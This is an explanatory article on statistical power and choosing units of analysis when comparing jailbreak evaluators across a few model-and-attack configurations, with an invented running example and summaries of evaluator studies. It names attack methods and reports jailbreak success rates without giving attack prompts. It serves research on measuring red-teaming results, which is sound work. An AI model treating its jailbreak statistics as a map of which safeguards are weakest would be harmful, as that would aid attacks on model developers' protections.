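# Statistical power when comparing evaluators across a small number of independent configurations

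## What an evaluator comparison measures

Statistical power is the probability that a study detects a difference of a stated size when that difference exists. It rises with the size of the difference and the number of independent measurements, and it falls as the measurements get noisier. Power matters in any comparison of two methods, and the methods here are evaluators. An evaluator assigns a verdict or a score to an output of an AI system. It can be a simple search for refusal phrases, a classifier trained for the job, or a general-purpose language model with instructions to grade (often called an LLM judge).

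Researchers often use evaluators to study jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a language model produce material its developers trained it to refuse. They send a target model a set of harmful requests using some attack method, then report the attack success rate, the share of attempts that worked. Large studies produce too many responses for people to read, so an evaluator labels each attempt a success or a failure, and its errors carry over into the success rate.

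Those errors can change a conclusion. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) applied eight evaluators to identical outputs from two Llama models. Under one attack method, human labels put the success rate at 4.2% against Llama-2 and 5.0% against Llama-3, which is hardly any difference. The classifier published with *HarmBench* (2024), a benchmark of attacks and defences, gave 4.4% and 1.9%, making Llama-2 look less safe. OpenAI's moderation tool reversed the order, with 3.5% and 7.7%. Only the moderation tool's gap stayed statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, but a paper that used just one of these evaluators could have named either model as the safer.

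### Reference labels and configurations

To compare two evaluators, a researcher gives both of them the same responses and checks every verdict against a reference label. The reference label is a verdict from a source that the researcher is prepared to trust more, usually a human reader. An evaluator's accuracy on m responses is then

accuracy = (number of verdicts that match the reference label) / m.

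Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, calls this quantity agreement rather than correctness because human annotations also contain mistakes. That term seems right, although "accuracy" is more common.

An evaluator has to be checked against human labels one response at a time. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) points out that an evaluator and a human can arrive at the same overall success rate while disagreeing about which attempts succeeded. In the Llama comparison, the moderation tool flagged 58 of the 1,040 labelled responses as successes (5.6%) and the human annotator flagged 48 (4.6%). Although these rates are similar, the tool missed 35 of the annotator's 48 successes and flagged 45 responses that the annotator had rejected.

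A configuration is one combination of conditions that produces outputs, typically one target model under one attack method. (*Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) instead uses the word for a single parameter setting of an attack.) Configurations matter because an evaluator's accuracy varies between them. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that an automated set-up agreed with human labels on 89.0% of 600 responses overall, but its error rates differed by model and by subject. It missed 11.4% of the true jailbreaks in the cyber domain and 33% in biology. The gap between two evaluators also varies. In a small agreement study in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), the HarmBench classifier beat a GPT-4 judge by 0.6 percentage points in one setting and by 5.3 in another. A researcher who wants to know whether one evaluator is better than another in general therefore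 has to examine how the gap varies across several configurations.

### A running example

This section and later ones use the same invented data. Evaluators A and B each judge m = 200 responses from each of G = 8 configurations, marking each response as a success or failure. Each configuration pairs a different target model with a different attack method, and humans have labelled all 1,600 responses.

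A and B disagree on 20% of the responses, which comes to 40 in every configuration. Since there are only two possible verdicts, exactly one of the evaluators is right whenever they disagree. The responses on which they agree cancel out of the comparison, and the configuration-level difference d, A's accuracy minus B's, comes entirely from the other 40:

d = (responses only A got right − responses only B got right) / m.

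| Configuration | A's accuracy | B's accuracy | Only A right | Only B right | d (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.5% | 80.5% | 25 | 15 | +5 |
| 2 | 86.0% | 74.0% | 32 | 8 | +12 |
| 3 | 84.0% | 86.0% | 18 | 22 | −2 |
| 4 | 86.5% | 77.5% | 29 | 11 | +9 |
| 5 | 85.5% | 70.5% | 35 | 5 | +15 |
| 6 | 87.0% | 85.0% | 22 | 18 | +2 |
| 7 | 81.5% | 86.5% | 15 | 25 | −5 |
| 8 | 83.0% | 79.0% | 24 | 16 | +4 |
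| Mean | 84.9% | 79.9% | 25 | 15 | +5 |

In configuration 2, for instance, A alone was right 32 times and B alone 8 times, a difference of 24 out of 200, or 12 points. A leads in six of the eight rows and by 5 points on average.

Some of the variation in the last column is due to chance in which 200 responses were sampled from each configuration, and the rest reflects real differences between configurations. For example, A may handle one target model's writing style better than another's. Because this example is invented, we can set the standard deviation of A's true advantage across configurations at 6 points. With real data, a researcher could only estimate it.

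Is A better, then? The usual procedure starts from a null hypothesis, a statement that there is nothing to find. Here it says that A's true advantage, averaged over configurations of this kind, is 0 points. A test then measures how badly the data fit that statement. The familiar t-test does it in a few steps:

- The eight differences have a standard deviation of 6.8 points.
- Dividing by the square root of 8 gives 2.4 points, the standard error, which says how far a mean of eight such differences typically strays from the true average.
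- The observed mean of 5 points is 2.08 standard errors away from 0.
- For eight rows, that corresponds to a p-value of 0.076.

The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one, calculated on the assumption that the null hypothesis is true. If A and B were equally accurate on average, about 7.6% of studies like this one would still show a lead this large relative to its scatter, for one evaluator or the other. (It is easy to misread this as a 7.6% chance that A and B are equal. The calculation assumes that they are equal, so it cannot say how likely that is.)

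A false positive is a reported difference where none exists. Researchers commonly accept a 5% risk of one, so they report a difference only when the p-value is below 0.05. By that rule, the table does not establish that A is better, even though A does better in six of the eight rows.

If A's true average advantage is 5 points, this design has about 44% power with the same t-test and 5% rule, so more than half of studies with eight such configurations would fail to detect the advantage. The design's smallest detectable difference, meaning the true advantage needed to reach the conventional 80% power, is about 7.8 points. A researcher can calculate both figures before collecting data by guessing the noise and the spread between configurations, but can calculate the p-value only from the results.

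### Two recent comparisons

Mu's study, from September 2026, gives some idea of how large the gaps are that people want to detect. It compares six evaluators that recur in the jailbreak literature, using two sets of human-labelled responses. The first set, JailbreakQR, has 400 responses from four target models under five attack methods. Three annotators labelled each response as failed, partially successful or successful, and Mu counted partial success as success. The second set, JailMeter-Eva, has 330 responses from a single model, GPT-4o mini, under eight attack methods. It leaves out explicit refusals because they are too easy to judge.

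Five of the six evaluators need a general-purpose language model as a judge, and Mu gave all five the same one. Any remaining differences among those five would therefore come from their procedures, meaning the questions they use and the way they combine the judge model's answers. JADES, which breaks a harmful request into weighted sub-questions and scores the response on each, reached 92.3% accuracy on the first set and 95.2% on the second. StrongReject, which first checks for a refusal and then rates how specific and convincing the response is, reached 89.5% and 93.0%. JailbreakBench, which uses one overall verdict, reached 85.5% on the second set.

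That last figure is less good than it sounds, because only 73 of the 330 responses in the second set are successes, and an evaluator that marked every response as failed would score 77.9%. Researchers therefore also report precision, the share of an evaluator's reported successes that humans also labelled as successes, and recall, the share of the human-labelled successes that the evaluator correctly identifies. JailbreakBench's precision on this set was 64.7%, so about a third of the successes it reported were failures according to the human labels.

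There are far fewer configurations than responses. The first set has at most 20 configurations (four models and five attack methods), with about 20 responses each if the sample was spread evenly. The second set has eight. Mu's accuracy figures pool the responses in each set and have no confidence intervals, so they do not show how the gaps vary between configurations. JADES leads StrongReject by 11 responses out of 400 in the first set and by 7 out of 330 in the second. The order is the same in both sets, which is some reassurance, but leads of 2.8 and 2.2 points are well under the 7.8 points that the running example could reliably detect. Smaller leads would be detectable if the true spread between configurations in Mu's data is below 6 points, which is possible but cannot be checked from pooled figures.

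The ranking also calls for caution because an "evaluator" in a comparison is a procedure together with the model that carries it out, and a result about one pairing may not hold for another. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built JailMeter-Eva in *JailMeter* to test their own evaluator, also called JailMeter. With GPT-4o mini as the judge model, they measured 97.27% accuracy for JailMeter and 80.89% for StrongReject. With Mu's choice of judge model, StrongReject's accuracy on the same 330 responses rose to 93.0%, and JailMeter was no longer among the top two.

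*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) reports much larger gaps between evaluators. Gao took 596 responses from the HarmBench validation set, each labeled by three human annotators, and used the majority label as the reference. The HarmBench classifier had a recall of 0.974 and a precision of 0.835, so it missed few harmful responses but flagged some harmless ones. Three small open language models, prompted to act as judges, had precision between 0.81 and 0.94, but their recall was only 0.65, 0.17 and 0.06. Gao did not tune the prompts and notes that part of the low recall may come from their wording.

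Gao does not state how many configurations the 596 responses represent. *HarmBench* describes the validation set as a selection from the outputs of all its models under all its baseline attacks, and the full benchmark covers 33 models and 18 attack methods, though not in every combination. The responses therefore probably come from a great many configurations, with very few from each, which is the reverse of the running example. With so few responses per configuration, a configuration-level difference is almost impossible to estimate. This hardly matters for a gap as large as the one between 0.97 and 0.06. The number of configurations starts to matter when the evaluators all perform reasonably well and lie a few points apart, as JADES and StrongReject do, which is also when a researcher most needs help choosing between them.

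### Why configurations are scarce

Adding rows to the table would help, but each new row requires access to another target model or attack method, a run of the method against the model, and new human labels.

Researchers can lose access to a model for mundane reasons. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of evaluators with 6,642 human labels, leaves out proprietary models partly because sending harmful queries frequently led to account suspensions. Runs can also be slow. According to *HarmBench*, the attack method GCG takes 20 minutes to produce one test case against a 7-billion-parameter model on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor. At that speed, the 200 test cases for one row of the running example would take about 67 hours on one processor.

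Labelling is often the tightest limit on the number of configurations, because each added attack method needs labels for every target model. *A Coin Flip for Safety* gives this as the reason for stopping at five attack methods and four models, which still required its team to label 2,370 responses themselves and use a labelling service for another 4,272. Wan and colleagues had four configurations but human labels for only two of them, all from one annotator.

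Compared with all this, collecting another hundred responses from a configuration that is already running takes little work, so studies tend to collect many responses from few configurations. Planning tools can encourage this habit. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language-model evaluations, calculates how many items a researcher needs to detect a given gap at 80% power. The running example has plenty of items (1,600), but responses from the same configuration share whatever makes A strong or weak there. It has only eight rows, which may be too few to tell which evaluator is better.

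## Deciding which configurations count as independent

The t-test on the running example used eight numbers, one per configuration, although humans had labelled 1,600 responses. If a researcher pooled the responses instead, A would still lead by 5 points, since only A is right on 200 of them and only B on 120, but the standard error would drop from 2.4 points to 1.1. The lead would then be 4.5 standard errors from 0, and the p-value would fall from 0.076 to below 0.00001.

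The two calculations differ in their unit of analysis, which is whatever a study counts as one independent observation. Two observations are independent when knowing how one departs from the average doesn't help predict the other. Responses from the same configuration are not independent. A leads by 15 points in configuration 5, so anyone who has seen its first 100 responses can guess that A will do well on the next 100. They can guess much less about configuration 7, where B leads.

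Pseudoreplication is the error of counting repeated measurements of one unit as separate units. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, lists it among the common failures in analysing language-model data and asks researchers to define the unit while designing the experiment. The timing matters because a researcher who chooses the unit after seeing the p-value under each definition is in effect choosing the result.

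### Finding the unit

The procedure has three steps:

1. State the population that the claim is about. "A is more accurate than B" could refer to these eight configurations, to open models under well-known attack methods, or to models that nobody has released yet.
2. List what the responses share. The usual candidates are the target model, the attack method, the set of harmful requests, the human labeller and the evaluator's own settings.
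3. Take the highest level on that list that the researcher sampled separately and that the claim has to extend across.

In the running example, the claim is about configurations of this kind in general. The responses in a row share a target model and an attack method, and no other row uses either of them. The row is therefore the unit, and G = 8. Lin likewise recommends reducing each group to one number, here d, and analysing those numbers when the researcher is interested in the group-level summary.

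The number of independent units in a dataset depends on the claim. If all eight rows had used the same target model, each with a different attack method, a researcher would have eight units for a claim about new attack methods against that model, but only one for a claim about new models. Results from one model give no information about how much results vary between models.

Labellers are easy to forget at the second step. If one person labelled everything and tended to count half-answers as successes, that habit would favour the more lenient evaluator in every row. The rows would then agree with each other, and their spread would not reveal the problem. With one labeller, the safe claim is about agreement with that labeller. Having a second person label part of the data at least shows how far the habit is personal. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports reviewing 90 of its labelling service's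 assignments and agreeing with 95% of them on whether a response was harmful.

### Why an evaluator's advantage varies

Pooling would do little damage if A's advantage were the same everywhere, but the 6,642-label audit in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (March 2026) is good evidence that evaluators' performance varies. It tested four evaluators on 20 combinations of model and attack method, all starting from the same 100 harmful requests. For the main comparison, the team balanced the data so that humans had rated half of the responses in each combination as harmful. This left 2,746 responses, on which random guessing would score 50%.

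When the attack was only a direct request, the HarmBench classifier correctly classified 45% of the outputs from Llama-3.1-8B and 58% of those from Gemma-27B. A combination has about 137 balanced responses on average, so each accuracy has a standard error of roughly 4 points. The 13-point gap is a little over two standard errors of the difference, and the team chose it as an illustration, so it would be weak evidence alone.

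Other results in the audit support this. The evaluator JailJudge scored between 0.48 and 0.64, depending on the attack method, at separating harmful from harmless outputs of Llama-3.1-8B (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The type of request also mattered. Keeping only the 41 requests that were easiest to judge raised the evaluators' average accuracy to 70%, from either 57% or 53% (the paper reports both figures). Some of that increase comes from the selection itself, since the team chose the 41 requests by how accurately the evaluators judged them.

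The low absolute numbers warrant more caution than the variation does. Humans labelled only responses that another evaluator, a fine-tuned version of StrongReject, had flagged as harmful. This filter removes most of the plain refusals that any evaluator gets right, so "close to chance" describes performance on a hard subset. The filter may also have let through different kinds of mistakes for different models, which would account for some of the variation.

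Variation in accuracy does not by itself make d vary. If a difficult configuration lowered the accuracy of A and B by 10 points each, the loss would cancel in the subtraction. It does not cancel when the evaluators rely on different features of the text. A search for refusal phrases will misclassify responses in which the target model declines in unusual words, while a trained classifier may handle those responses but misclassify the garbled text that some attack methods produce. Each configuration then has its own true difference. The standard deviation of these differences is the between-configuration spread, τ, which is 6 points in the running example. The audit does not estimate τ for any pair of evaluators, though an estimate would be very useful to a researcher planning a comparison.

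### Models crossed with attack methods

Real studies rarely give each configuration its own model and attack method, as the running example does. It is far more convenient to take four models and two attack methods and run every combination, which also gives eight cells. This is a crossed design, because every level of one factor meets every level of the other. (Responses, by contrast, are nested in configurations, since each response belongs to only one.)

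Those eight cells are not eight independent units. If A happens to suit one model's writing style, it gains in both of that model's cells, and if A suits one attack method it gains in four cells at once. With M models and K attack methods, the variance of the average difference is

variance = (model variance)/M + (attack variance)/K + (pairing variance)/(MK) + (noise variance)/(MK).

The first two variances describe how much A's advantage depends on the model and on the attack method. The pairing variance is the additional variation specific to each combination of the two. The noise variance, σ²/m, is the within-configuration noise from seeing only m responses in a cell.

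A standard deviation of 6 points across configurations is a variance of 36. Suppose the model, the attack method and their pairing contribute 12 each, though a real study would have to estimate the split. With 200 responses per cell and evaluators disagreeing on 20% of them, noise adds a variance of about 10 per cell. Crossing four models with two attack methods then gives the mean difference between evaluators a variance of 12/4 + 12/2 + 12/8 + 10/8 = 11.75, or a standard error of 3.4 points. Eight configurations that share no model or attack method give 46/8 = 5.75, or 2.4 points. The variance from the eight crossed configurations is about what four unrelated ones would give.

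An ordinary t-test treats the eight cells as independent and estimates the standard error from the variation between them. Cells that share a model or a method vary less than unrelated ones, so the estimate would typically be about 2.2 points when the true figure is 3.4.

Adding models to this design helps less and less:

| Design | Cells | Standard error (points) | Power for a true advantage of 5 points |
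|---|---|---|---|
| 8 models, each with its own attack method | 8 | 2.40 | 55% |
| 4 models × 2 attack methods | 8 | 3.43 | 31% |
| 8 models × 2 attack methods | 16 | 2.98 | 39% |
| 20 models × 2 attack methods | 40 | 2.67 | 46% |
| 100 models × 2 attack methods | 200 | 2.50 | 52% |
| Unlimited models × 2 attack methods | unlimited | 2.45 | 53% |
| 4 models × 4 attack methods | 16 | 2.72 | 45% |
| 8 models × 8 attack methods | 64 | 1.83 | 78% |

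The attack variance divided by 2 is 6 however many models the researcher adds, so the standard error cannot fall below 2.45 points. Even with unlimited models, two attack methods give a slightly larger standard error than the eight unrelated configurations in the top row.

The powers in the table are also too high, because they assume that the researcher already knows the variances. Estimating the spread from the data lowers the top row from 55% to the 44% given earlier. The loss is severe with two attack methods, because two numbers give a very poor estimate of how much attack methods vary. A t-test based on them has at most about 13% power, again however many models there are.

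If the number of labels is the main constraint, a wide grid with few responses in each cell can be the better choice. Spreading the same 1,600 labels over the 64 cells in the bottom row, 25 to a cell, gives a standard error of 2.1 points, but it requires running 64 combinations.

Psychologists met this problem decades ago, in experiments where a sample of people responds to a sample of words. Researchers used to treat the people as a sample but the words as fixed, then draw conclusions about language in general. Herbert Clark's 1973 paper on the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy" made the objection famous, though the blog post *The stimuli-as-fixed-effect fallacy* recounts that Coleman had raised it in 1964. Clark called both people and words random factors, meaning that those in the study stand in for others it could have used. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017) give the clinical example of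 a trial of a new therapy for depression, whose results should generalise to other patients and other therapists.

Ignoring one of the factors can produce too many false positives. In Forster and Dickinson's simulations in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, tests that treated only the people or only the words as random had false-positive rates at least ten times the intended rate in extreme cases. Tests that allowed for both factors became very conservative when the words varied little.

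Westfall, Kenny and Judd worked out the consequences for power in *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments* (2014). Conventional power analysis gives the wrong answer for a crossed design because it ignores random variation among stimuli. When that variation is included, power typically stays below 100% no matter how many participants are added, and the maximum may be low if there are few stimuli. Target models and attack methods are crossed in the same way as participants and stimuli, and the smaller of the two numbers usually determines the maximum power.

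### Related models, reworded prompts and repeated runs

Target models with different names can still have much in common, because developers often build several models on one base model or release several sizes of one design. Two of the four targets in *A Coin Flip for Safety* are Gemma models. If an evaluator's advantage depends partly on the model family, results from related models are partly redundant. Suppose the eight configurations in the running example came from four families, two models from each, and family accounted for half of the true variance. The standard error would rise from 2.4 to 2.8 points, about the same as with six unrelated configurations.

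The family name is an imperfect guide to how much two models share. *Post-Training Recipe, More Than Model Family, Shapes Multi-Agent LLM Conversational Behavior* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared four models built from the same Llama-3.1-8B base with different later training. When the models replied to posts from the same partner, their hedging rates ranged from 20% to 40% of replies. The two models from the Tülu 3 project stayed within 2 percentage points of each other with every partner. The hedging was detected with a word list that had only fair agreement with a language-model judge on these data. Hedging is also very different from judging jailbreaks. Still, the result suggests recording both the base model and the later training, and being most doubtful that two models are independent when they share both.

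Repeated runs are a simpler case. A random seed fixes the chance element in a model's sampling, so running a configuration again with a new seed gives more responses from the same configuration. Doubling m from 200 to 400 with repeated runs would at best lower the standard error in the running example from 2.4 points to 2.3. It would do less if the new runs reused the same requests, because repeated attempts at one request resemble each other. The audit allowed one attack method up to 10,000 attempts per request, so a study could collect a very large number of responses from a few dozen requests.

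Reworded prompts look more like new conditions, so researchers are more tempted to count them as units. *Measured or Real?* (Li and Ni, 2026) introduces a test that shows what can go wrong when a comparison ignores prompt variation. The study compares language models on multiple-choice questions, so it applies to evaluators only by analogy. Each model answered 2,365 questions under 16 prompts, which combined four wordings of the instructions with four orders of the answer options. It did this once with no solved examples in the prompt and once with two.

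For the split-grid test, Li and Ni randomly divided the 16 prompts into two halves and compared a model's accuracy on one half with its accuracy on the other. Both halves test the same model, so any winner is false. They made 200 such splits for every model on every benchmark, 9,600 in all. A pooled comparison, which averaged the results with and without solved examples, produced a false winner in 1,797 splits (18.7%). A method that kept the two settings separate, and declared a winner only if both clearly favored the same half, produced a false winner in 342 (3.6%).

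The stricter method does better because it requires agreement between two settings, not because it uses the right unit. Both methods calculate their standard errors from the variation between questions and treat the prompts as fixed. Requiring agreement also reduces the stricter method's power. In simulations with small but real gaps, it gave the correct verdict for 4.5% of pairs, while the pooled comparison found a winner in 33.3%.

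Even 3.6% is high for this test, because both methods use strict thresholds that Li and Ni corrected for the many pairs of models on each benchmark. On the ARC-Easy benchmark, the stricter method produced 157 false winners in 3,000 trials with split prompts, but only 2 in 21,000 in a separate check where both sides had the same prompts. Adding more questions can't fix this, since the bias comes from the prompts. Li and Ni propose giving every model the same prompts, and they restrict their statistical guarantee to those prompts.

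Evaluators that judge the same responses meet the equivalent condition for the target models' prompts. They do not meet it for their own instructions, because an LLM judge has a prompt of its own, a sampling setting, and some rule for turning its reply into a verdict. How far such choices can move a result is the subject of Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *SafetyRepro*. They scored three open models on five benchmarks related to safety and alignment, varying the prompt template, the sampling settings, the number of solved examples and the scoring rule. (They call each combination of these a configuration. "Setting" avoids a clash here.)

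The two most striking results are weaker than they look. On TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, 23 of the 48 settings went against the majority verdict for one pair of models, partly because the settings used two scoring rules that measure different things. Among settings where the model wrote out its answer, the minority share was 36%, and among the 12 that compared the probabilities of fixed answers, no pair reversed. On XSTest, which tests for needless refusals, all six possible orderings of the three models appeared under some setting, but the sixth appeared only with fairly random sampling.

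A comparison that runs evaluator A with a single prompt tests only one implementation of A. Trying four wordings of that prompt on the eight configurations would produce 32 differences, but still from only eight configurations. Averaging over the wordings within each configuration keeps the configuration as the unit of analysis and makes the result depend less on one phrasing. Li and colleagues handled random seeds this way, averaging five runs into one score.

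### A fixed panel or a sample of configurations

So far, the eight configurations have been a sample from a larger set of similar ones. A researcher can also make a claim about those eight alone, which makes them a fixed panel. The standard error then excludes the spread between configurations, because the claim doesn't cover any others, and the only uncertainty left comes from which responses the researcher happened to collect.

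This brings back the standard error of 1.1 points from the pooled calculation. On a fixed panel, A's lead of 5 points has a 95% confidence interval (a range that would contain the true value in 95% of such studies) from about 2.8 to 7.2 points. If the eight configurations are a sample, the interval runs from about −0.7 to 10.7. The data therefore establish that A is more accurate on these eight configurations, and leave open whether it is more accurate on configurations like them. Pooling turns into pseudoreplication when someone uses the narrow interval to support the broad claim. (Even the narrow one needs the responses within a configuration to be independent, so repeated attempts at the same request remain a problem.)

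The fixed panel suits some purposes well. The maintainers of a benchmark with a settled list of models and attack methods need an evaluator that works on that list, and have no reason to accept a wider interval to cover models they will never test. The blog post *The stimuli-as-fixed-effect fallacy* similarly argues that treating stimuli as fixed in psychology is sometimes correct and sometimes debatable. *SafetyRepro* is openly a fixed-panel study. It defines no wider population of settings or models, and finding two models ranked in both orders on its grid is enough to prove that the choice of setting can reverse a verdict there.

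Fixed panels go out of date, but readers generalise from them anyway. Someone choosing an evaluator for next year's models wants to know how it will do on outputs that do not exist yet, and a sentence such as "A is the more accurate evaluator" may lead them to assume that the study has answered that question. The same problem applies to replications. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* argues that a replication should draw new stimuli as well as new participants, and often more of them, in case the original result came from quirks of the original set. By that reasoning, collecting fresh responses from the same eight configurations would confirm only the fixed-panel claim.

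A study can also fix one factor and sample the other. Li and Ni apply a workable rule before the analysis. They treat a factor as fixed if the reported result specifies its level, as in "accuracy with two solved examples". If the result does not specify the level and any level could stand in for another, they treat the levels as a sample and average over them. When in doubt, they treat the factor as fixed and report each level separately. For the grid of four models and two attack methods, a researcher could name both methods in the claim and generalise only to new models. The unit is then the model, with its two cells averaged into one difference. This removes the attack variance and lowers the standard error from 3.4 points to 2.4. But G is now 4, and a t-test on four numbers requires a lead of 3.2 standard errors, compared with 2.4 for a test on eight.

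Treating configurations as a sample has its own weakness, because researchers rarely select them at random. They choose models they can download, run and afford. *A Coin Flip for Safety* selected open models that were state of the art at the time and cheap enough to evaluate at scale, along with five of the most used attack methods. Li and colleagues planned to include a Llama model but replaced it with Yi-1.5-9B because of access restrictions. These decisions are sensible, but the statistics assume that every configuration in the population had a known chance of selection, and in these studies that chance is unknown.

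In the same debate in psycholinguistics, Raaijmakers and colleagues replied to Clark that experimenters do not always choose words at random, and that carefully matching words across conditions greatly reduces the bias (summarised in lecture slides by Schuurman, 2011). Evaluator comparisons are already matched as closely as possible, because A and B judge identical responses. This removes the effect of a configuration being hard for both, but it does not reduce τ, which is the variation in the difference between them. The reply therefore gives little reason to ignore τ here.

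The direction of the error depends on how the researcher chose the models. Deliberately picking very different models tends to overestimate the spread and make the conclusions too cautious, while picking popular ones may bring in several closely related models and underestimate it. If the study has no proprietary models, the eight differences contain no information about how A and B compare on them, whichever test is used. A claim about "open models of up to about 30 billion parameters, under widely used attack methods" is narrower than one about evaluators in general, but the configurations might plausibly represent that population.

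## How many configurations are needed to detect a given difference

A researcher who treats the configuration as the unit of analysis can use a short formula to calculate what difference a planned study could detect. The inputs are the number of configurations G, the number of responses m in each, the rate at which the two evaluators disagree, and the between-configuration spread τ. The researcher chooses G and m, and can usually guess the disagreement rate from a small trial run. The spread often affects the result most, but it is much harder to guess.

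### The standard error and its floor

The observed difference in any one configuration is a sum of three parts:

d = Δ + u + e.

The researcher wants to know Δ, A's true advantage averaged over all configurations of this kind. The term u is the amount by which A's true advantage in this particular configuration differs from Δ, and its standard deviation is τ. The term e is the error from seeing only m responses. Its variance is σ²/m, where σ² is the variance contributed by a single response.

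Each response scores +1 if only evaluator A is right, −1 if only B is right, and 0 if they agree. When the evaluators disagree on 20% of responses and have similar accuracy, the variance of these scores, σ², is about 0.20, or 2,000 squared percentage points. Dividing by 200 responses gives a within-configuration noise of 10 squared percentage points.

Since u and e are independent, their variances add. Averaging over G independent configurations then divides the total by G:

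standard error = √((τ² + σ²/m) / G).

In the running example this is √((36 + 10)/8), or 2.4 points.

Increasing the number of responses per configuration, m, reduces σ²/m, which is 10 here, but leaves τ² at 36. With eight configurations, the standard error therefore cannot fall below τ/√G = 6/√8, or 2.1 points. Raising m from 200 to 1,000 would lower the standard error only from 2.4 points to 2.2, and would require 8,000 labelled responses in total. Keeping m at 200 and adding eight more configurations would lower it to 1.7 points, with 3,200 labelled responses in total.

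The noise term is as small as 10 only because A and B judge the same responses. If each evaluator judged its own random sample of 200 responses from a configuration, the variance per response would be about 0.29, and the noise term would rise to about 14. Miller's guide to statistics for language-model evaluations, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), calls this kind of pairing a "free" reduction in variance and recommends it wherever feasible.

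The floor also assumes that the configurations come from a very large population. If the population is small, the sample covers much of it, which leaves less uncertainty. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) includes a correction for this in its formula for planning benchmarks whose problems share sources. The correction multiplies the between-source variance by 1 minus the share of sources sampled. If the claim in the running example covers 20 named configurations and the researcher picks 8 at random, the between-configuration variance of 36 is multiplied by 1 − 8/20, and the standard error falls from 2.4 points to 2.0. If the claim covers only the 8 configurations in the study, the factor is 0 and the standard error is 1.1 points, the same as for the fixed panel.

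### What the 1,600 responses are worth

Survey statisticians reach the same standard error by starting from the pooled responses and working out how much precision the clustering costs. Their measure is the design effect, the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance of a mean:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Here ρ is the intraclass correlation, the share of the total variance that lies between clusters, or τ²/(τ² + σ²). In the running example it is 36/2,036, or 0.018. The formula multiplies ρ by 199, so even this small correlation produces a design effect of 4.5. The 1,600 responses therefore provide as much information about Δ as about 350 independent ones. Even unlimited responses from the same eight configurations would be equivalent to only about 450 independent ones.

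Qiu tested predictions of this kind on real benchmark results. GSM-Symbolic is a set of school mathematics problems in which each template produces many variants of one question. When Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems, each from a different template, a small mathematics model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. When the 100 problems were 10 variants from each of 10 templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points.

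The simple formula did not predict this increase very well. On held-out questions the standard deviation grew by a factor of 3.52, and the design effect implied 2.77. Most of the shortfall came from the finite pool, because a draw of 100 different templates already covers much of what is available. With the corrections for finite pools, the prediction was 3.49. (These scores belong to a single model, so they include differences in difficulty that a paired comparison of two evaluators would partly cancel.)

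Ignoring the clustering affects both the planning and the test. If a researcher treats all 1,600 responses as independent, the standard error is 1.1 points, and the study appears to have 80% power to detect a true advantage of 3.1 points. The correct t-test on eight differences would detect that advantage about 20% of the time.

If the researcher also tests the pooled responses, false positives become common. In the pooled test, a difference is significant whenever the mean is more than 1.96 × 1.1, or about 2.2, points from 0. When A and B are equally accurate on average, the mean of eight configurations varies around 0 with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, so it falls outside those limits about 36% of the time, rather than the 5% the researcher believes.

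Clustered standard errors are the usual fix, and Miller gives a version for paired comparisons. The calculation adds up the deviations from the overall mean within each cluster, squares each cluster's total, sums the squares, takes the square root and divides by the number of responses. If responses in a cluster tend to deviate in the same direction, the cluster's total is large and so is the standard error. If their deviations are unrelated, the result is close to the ordinary standard error.

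Adjusting for clustering can make the standard error much larger. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found a clustered standard error of 1.34 points and an ordinary one of 0.44. On MGSM, which has each question in several languages, the figures were 1.62 and 0.86. On RACE-H, another reading test, the adjustment increased the standard error by only about a tenth.

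Those tests have between 250 and 1,045 clusters, and Miller's formula needs more care with only eight. When every configuration has the same number of responses, the formula reduces to the square root of the summed squared deviations of the eight differences from their mean, divided by G. For the running example that is √324/8, or 2.25 points. This is slightly below the t-test's 2.4 because it lacks the usual correction for having estimated the mean. Miller divides the difference by its standard error and compares the result with the normal distribution. For A's lead of 5 points, this gives a p-value of 0.026, compared with 0.076 from the t-test. The researcher would therefore declare A the winner using a method that accounts for the clustering but has a false-positive rate of about 11% with eight configurations.

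Qiu found a similar weakness in the cluster bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling whole clusters from the data. With 10 templates, its nominal 95% intervals contained the true score in 85% of draws. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from 12 code repositories, they contained it in 53% of draws with two repositories and never with one, because resampling a single cluster always gives the same data.

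### The smallest detectable difference

When there are few configurations, the t-test uses a larger critical value, which is the number of standard errors by which the mean has to differ from 0 to be significant. The critical value is 2.36 for eight configurations and 1.96 for a very large sample.

Power calculations use the noncentral t distribution, which the t statistic follows when there is a real difference. This distribution is shifted away from 0 and somewhat skewed. The size of the shift is the true difference divided by its true standard error. The smallest detectable difference is the one whose shift puts 80% of the distribution beyond the critical value. For G = 8, that shift is 3.27 standard errors. A standard error is the standard deviation of d divided by √8, so the smallest detectable difference is 3.27/√8 = 1.16 standard deviations of d.

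| G | Critical value of t | Smallest detectable difference (standard deviations of d) | In the running example, with m = 200 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.78 | 1.68 | 11.4 |
| 6 | 2.57 | 1.43 | 9.7 |
| 8 | 2.36 | 1.16 | 7.8 |
| 10 | 2.26 | 1.00 | 6.8 |
| 12 | 2.20 | 0.89 | 6.0 |
| 16 | 2.13 | 0.75 | 5.1 |
| 20 | 2.09 | 0.66 | 4.5 |
| 30 | 2.05 | 0.53 | 3.6 |

The third column applies to any paired comparison at 80% power and a two-sided 5% level if the differences are roughly normal. The last column is the third column multiplied by 6.8 points, the standard deviation of d in the running example.

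Adding configurations helps most when there are few to begin with. Going from 5 to 10 lowers the smallest detectable difference by about 40%. The larger sample alone would lower it by 29%, and the rest of the reduction comes from a better estimate of the spread, which lowers the critical value.

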